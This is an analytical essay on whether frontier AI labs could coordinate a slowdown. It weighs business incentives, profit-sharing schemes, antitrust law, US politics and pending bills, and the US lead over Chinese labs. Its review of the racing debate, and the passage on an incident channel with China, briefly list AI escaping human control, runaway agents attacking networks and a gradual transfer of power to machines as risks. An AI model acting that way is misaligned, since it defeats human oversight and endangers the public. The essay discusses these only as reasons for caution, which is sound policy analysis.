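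Anthropic's growth is some evidence for this view. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a national security risk, and a divided appeals court upheld that label in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive away customers. Yet its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. The refusal probably lost it government business, but evidently didn't stop other customers from buying.

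The argument that caution is good for business works best for safety that customers can notice. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or delete its files. It has much less reason to pay extra to make the lab's next model less likely to escape human control, since it would get that benefit even if it bought from someone else. The bank also may not be willing to wait six weeks for it. Anthropic has warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors, which would make little sense if caution were always good for business.

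Avoiding accidents is also worth less to a lab than to the world, because a lab can't lose more than it owns. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Labs probably do profit from the first few precautions, which prevent embarrassing and fairly common failures. But they need some assurance from one another to take the expensive ones, which guard against rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

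### Sharing the winnings

AI companies might race less hard if the winner had to share its profits. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *windfall clause*, a binding promise by an AI company to give away a large part of any extreme profits to benefit humanity. Profits might count as extreme if they exceeded 1% of the world's economic output, which is more than $1 trillion a year. Signing now has a low expected cost because a company will probably never earn that much.

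For the same reason, the clause would barely affect how labs compete today. Anthropic made $974 million in the first quarter that it had an operating profit, and the threshold is more than 250 times that amount annualized. A lab could compete for hundreds of billions of dollars without having to share any of it. If one company came to control such powerful AI, a court might struggle to make it pay.

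The effect of making a lab pay for racing alone also depends on who gets the money. In the two-lab example at L = 15, a lab paces only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pace. If a lab that races alone has to pay 0.25 units to the public, that threshold falls to 40%, because racing becomes less attractive. If it pays the lab that paced instead, the threshold falls to 25%, because a lab that paces alone also loses less. Even at L = 5, where both labs would normally race, a payment of more than 1.5 units from the lab that races to the lab that paces would make pacing the better choice whatever the other lab did.

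An agreement like that would need a clear test of who had held back, or a lab that was merely slow could claim the reward. It would also have to hold once keeping it became expensive. From 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the caps to its non-profit. Its 2025 restructuring, which SoftBank's terms had encouraged, replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares before any investor had reached a cap. A small part of the idea remains, because the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a right to extra shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

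### Sharing the losses

Labs could instead compensate any lab that has to hold back a model. Suppose an auditor tells one of five labs to do so, and it loses $800 million in sales. If the other four each paid it $150 million, it would lose only $200 million. That loss would still give it a reason to be careful, but might be too small to tempt it to ignore the auditor. Some of the lost sales would go to the other four labs, offsetting part of their payments. But the labs would have trouble agreeing on how much the lab would have earned, since it has an incentive to exaggerate, and antitrust authorities would question payments between competitors.

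SpaceX owns xAI, a rival of Anthropic, but it also benefits from Anthropic's success because it rents computing power to Anthropic under a contract worth about $37 billion a year at full capacity. Nobody designed this arrangement to make the race safer. SpaceX would lose one of its best customers if Anthropic collapsed, but it gains when Anthropic uses more computing power, so it has no reason to welcome a long slowdown. Under the original contract in May, either company could leave with 90 days' notice, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power*. If that right survived the later changes, Anthropic could end the contract after paying about $9 billion in fees at the full rate. It would then have to find other chips, while SpaceX could give the chips Anthropic had been renting to xAI.

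## Antitrust law, politics and competition with China

Even if the heads of the frontier labs decided that a joint slowdown was worth the losses, they could still give three reasons for not agreeing to one: US law may forbid it, the president opposes it, and Chinese labs might carry on regardless.

### Why a pact to slow down could be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements between rivals to limit output, as illegal *per se*, regardless of the companies' reasons.

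According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat a pact among rival AI companies to improve their products more slowly as a limit on output. If the court decided that the pact's only purpose was to restrict production, it would probably rule the pact illegal even if the safety argument for it were compelling.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies can't defend a restriction on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The labs' case for pacing is uncomfortably similar, since they say competition pushes them to build AI too fast.

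Courts can fine a company $100 million or more for breaking the Sherman Act and send executives to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times their losses. In the two-lab example at L = 15, pacing together is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 4.5. If the expected cost of lawsuits reduced the value of pacing together by more than 0.5, each lab would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

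Lawyers disagree about how a court would classify an agreement between AI labs to slow development. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He would treat them as *ancillary restraints*, which are limits that serve a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with later releases as a side effect. Lawrence's argument would be stronger if the labs took this advice, because the delay would then serve a real joint project.

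### Sharing safety methods is different from agreeing on speed

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning covers much AI safety work, such as warning rivals about a flaw in a model. That reasoning doesn't clearly cover talks about release dates, spending on training or the pace of development.

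| Step | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lab delays its own model | Very low | It has agreed nothing with a rival |
| Labs share flaws, attacks and safety methods | Low | Each still decides what to build and when |
| Labs do safety research together | Low to moderate | Courts weigh the benefits and harms |
| Labs agree on tests that every model must pass before release | Uncertain | The tests could delay products or exclude rivals |
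| Labs agree to pause training or cap computing power | High | They limit what they produce |
| Labs obey a limit set by law | Very low | The government made the decision |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal statute, gives some protection to joint research. Courts must judge such ventures by the rule of reason, and if a venture has notified the government in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses instead of three times as much. Labs could use the statute to jointly develop better ways of detecting deception in models. But it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, as a pacing pact would.

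Labs could also face antitrust penalties for agreeing to limit their safety measures. Clubic reports that European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to cut them further than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A common minimum standard for AI would therefore carry less legal risk if every lab remained free to exceed it.

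OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared this work to airlines' cooperation on safety. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI is probably right that the labs can share methods and incident reports without a waiver, but that doesn't make it legal for them to agree on when to train their next models.

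Four subscribers to the labs' chatbots have already sued. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but don't want private companies to arrange it among themselves. They would have to prove an agreement existed, and as far as is publicly known, each lab decided on its own pauses in 2026. But a lawsuit can force companies to hand over the messages they sent one another, so even a weak case may discourage lab heads from talking.

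### What the authorities have done

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion. Ferguson is wary of letting the labs coordinate, but he also meets them about safety and helps lead the task force that oversees the White House accord.

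The Justice Department has been more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said that month that the department might update the 2014 guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

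On 3 December, the US Department of Justice published guidance on how companies should control their use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a guide to how prosecutors will judge misconduct. The guidance creates no new legal duties, and the department says it won't be a "general regulator" of AI. Labs that want to know whether they may pause together need separate guidance.

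Labs could ask for a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026. Four weeks later, it withdrew one from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*), so a lab can't count on a letter lasting. Customers can also still sue, though a court may find the letter persuasive.

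Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for coordination on AI safety but welcomed guidance. One warned that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may bar officials from weighing safety against a loss of competition. If so, guidance could protect shared tests and warnings, but an agreement on the pace of AI development would need an act of Congress.

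Congress has considered only a narrow antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from their models. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Banks–Schiff text would help labs warn each other, which is different from agreeing on a pause.

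The government could instead set the limit itself. Labs would not be conspiring by obeying a law, and they are allowed to lobby for one together. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the participants an antitrust defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an AI slowdown, and the president would have to want one.

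### Would a slowdown protect the big labs?

Ferguson says AI companies are asking for "barriers to entry", and Sacks calls the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, argues that if AI is as important as its makers say, a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver. The newsletter aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, adds that a lab helping to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

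A slowdown protects the leading AI companies from competition when newcomers must stop too, or must pay for audits that only a large company can afford. If only the leading companies stopped for four months, the best open models would roughly catch up.

Lawmakers can reduce the burden on newcomers by matching the rules to a company's size, as one House bill would. They can also let a public body set the thresholds, so that no lab judges its rivals. But a level of AI that is too dangerous for OpenAI to build is also too dangerous for a start-up, and a rule that stops both leaves OpenAI ahead. Any real limit will therefore give incumbents some protection.

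### What politicians want

President Trump rejected the September appeals within two days. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He signed the voluntary accord two weeks later, so he accepts some controls, but he has said that existing powers are enough. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) takes this as a sign that he wouldn't sign a new AI law.

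Members of both parties have proposed such laws. Most of these would make labs more careful without making them slower.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Only in an emergency |
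| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require labs to be able to shut down advanced systems | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Produce guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | No |
| Senate talks | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Require reasonable precautions, with government auditors and perhaps a power to block releases | Possibly |
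| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Permanently ban the development of superintelligence | Yes |

OpenAI supports both the Frontier Act and the Senate talks, but the two differ on whether states may go further. The Senate negotiators discussed blocking some state laws on AI risks. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would generally leave states free to enforce laws that protect people at least as well.

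Republicans control the House only until 3 January 2027. Before then, they hope to pass a bill that Obernolte co-wrote in the summer, which would fund a centre for AI standards and testing with $100 million a year, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

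Voters have given politicians some reason to act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, the question combined AI with data centres, and voters passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, so many respondents may have been thinking of electricity bills. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, campaigned against data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

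### What politicians risk and what they can offer

A politician who slows AI down can be blamed for lost jobs, delayed medicines and a Chinese lead. Shares in AI companies fell around the world on the first trading day after the September appeals, and many voters' pensions depend on such shares. If the law prevents a catastrophe, nobody can prove that one would have happened without it. Republicans who support the law would also have to oppose their own president.

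Politicians who support AI regulation may also face well-funded opponents. In 2025, a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says it wants a single national framework in place of differing state laws. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Brockman's recent call for limits on superintelligence would be more convincing if he also funded candidates who would write those limits into law.

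Industry lobbying doesn't always succeed. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied against a measure that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for its chips. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that a year later, congressional leaders agreed to add three stricter bills on chip sales and chipmaking equipment to the defence package. By then, Nvidia had lost much of its support in Washington. Both parties also find it easier to restrict China than to restrict American labs.

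Unlike companies, politicians can legalise an agreement between labs on how fast to develop AI, bind a lab that refuses to join, and demand documents under threat of punishment. Only governments can negotiate with Beijing. Lab heads who say coordination is impossible without these powers have a point, but they can also spend money and use their influence to get politicians to exercise them.

### How far behind China is

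The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown at American AI labs could also slow Chinese labs, because they learn so much from American ones. Many people who oppose a slowdown assume instead that Chinese labs would keep going at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and has less wind to fight. They can train their models on the answers of better American ones (*distillation*), copy proven techniques, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

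The estimate has four steps:

1. Measured by public releases, Chinese models are about seven months behind, according to the research group Epoch AI.
2. The top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates from past trends that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead.
3. The institute thinks distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch found.
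4. Without the chance to follow closely, Chinese labs would therefore be about 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 to 7.

The second and third steps match Epoch's figure, which is encouraging, but there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs gain more than 6.5 months, since they have other ways to follow US labs. It also thinks the true US lead is about two months longer than releases suggest, because US labs often use their best models internally for months before selling them.

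### What a slower America would lose

Labs could slow down by using less computing power for research. They would lose less of their lead than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, and each halving of it removes the same amount of time, a halving removes 3.25 months. The table extends the estimate on that assumption. The last two columns show how the results differ if close following wins back half of the lead, however long it is, or always 6.5 months.

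| US advantage in computing power | Lead without close following | Lead if following wins back half | Lead if following wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (today) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | none |

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would substantially reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. On these figures, that is right if US labs give up half of their computing power, but doubtful if they give up three-quarters. Gan's milder common rule, which cuts research from 50% of computing power to 7.7%, would remove almost nine months of the 13-month lead. Stricter chip controls would help preserve the lead, since halving China's computing power would make up for halving America's.

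US labs could also keep building but hold each new model back for longer. If they waited an extra six months before every release, Chinese labs would have to learn from models that were six months older, so the gap between the two countries' best models might stay the same or even widen. The wait would give labs more time for testing, but it would delay sales without slowing the growth of capabilities, and it would do nothing about a dangerous model that a lab is already using internally.

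Several things could make this estimate wrong. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences keep working, the US lead will grow even without holding models back, and holding them back will add less to it. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will keep working, partly because a thriving grey market resells access to Claude in China. If someone steals a model's weights, most of the lead could disappear in a day. Chinese labs also seem to be closest to US labs in programming, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement, so an average lead of seven months may overstate the US lead in that skill.

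These uncertainties matter little for the steps labs have taken so far. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up only about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead, even if it doesn't slow Chinese labs at all.

### The case for racing and the case against

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but first sets out the argument for it. That argument assumes that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's safety depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that AGI would bring enormous benefits and that alignment researchers need powerful models to study. If all this is true and racing adds little danger, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

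The philosophers reply that racing adds a lot of danger, even for the winner. They list five dangers: AI that escapes human control, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from winning the race, a chain of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so solving alignment wouldn't remove them all. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and solving alignment would only reduce it to about 19%.

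They also question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If it couldn't, coming second would be much less frightening.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but think that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own behaviour affects what its rival does. The assumption that China will race no matter what is the weakest part of the case for racing. American politicians who act on it make a Chinese race more likely. China might not slow down if America did, but the argument supports finding out through negotiation while the United States still has a lead to bargain with.

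### Talks with Beijing

After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Axios, the next exchange was due by November. The two governments had agreed to talk but had not agreed to any limits. The incident channel could still help a country whose networks are attacked by runaway AI agents find out quickly whether the other government sent them.

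Chinese officials have often said they want international rules. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry association. Like American promises, these commitments are weak evidence of whether the signatories would accept a slowdown.

The state newspaper China Daily was hostile to Amodei's September essay, Tom's Hardware reports. It compared his plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list, and said that a global framework without China "is not quite global". The complaint is self-interested but has some basis, because Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first and to stay ahead. American politicians who want both chip controls and a joint slowdown face a dilemma. The controls lengthen the US lead, which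 makes it safer to slow down, but they also make it easier for Beijing to believe that AI safety is an excuse for holding China back.

An agreement would also need terms for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and finds that none of them specifies what would make the whole treaty unnecessary. Their exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. For a cap on the computing power used in training, Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to raise the cap. Countries could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Such a clause might make an agreement easier to reach, because countries give up less by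 joining if they can leave.

### Which barriers are firm

Antitrust law is the strongest of the three barriers, but it blocks much less coordination than the labs' critics and some of their defenders suggest. Without help from the government, rival labs risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on how fast to train their models. They can still share safety methods, let outside evaluators test their models, publish their own conditions for stopping, and slow down independently.

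Congress and the president could remove the antitrust barrier with one law, but they don't yet want to. Politics is therefore the obstacle that depends most on people's choices, including whom lab heads and investors fund.

Competition with China limits how long the United States can slow AI development alone. A lead of 6 to 7 months leaves room for delays of weeks and perhaps a few months, and stricter chip controls could lengthen that lead. A slowdown of several years would need China's agreement, and nobody knows whether China would agree, because the two governments have only begun to talk.
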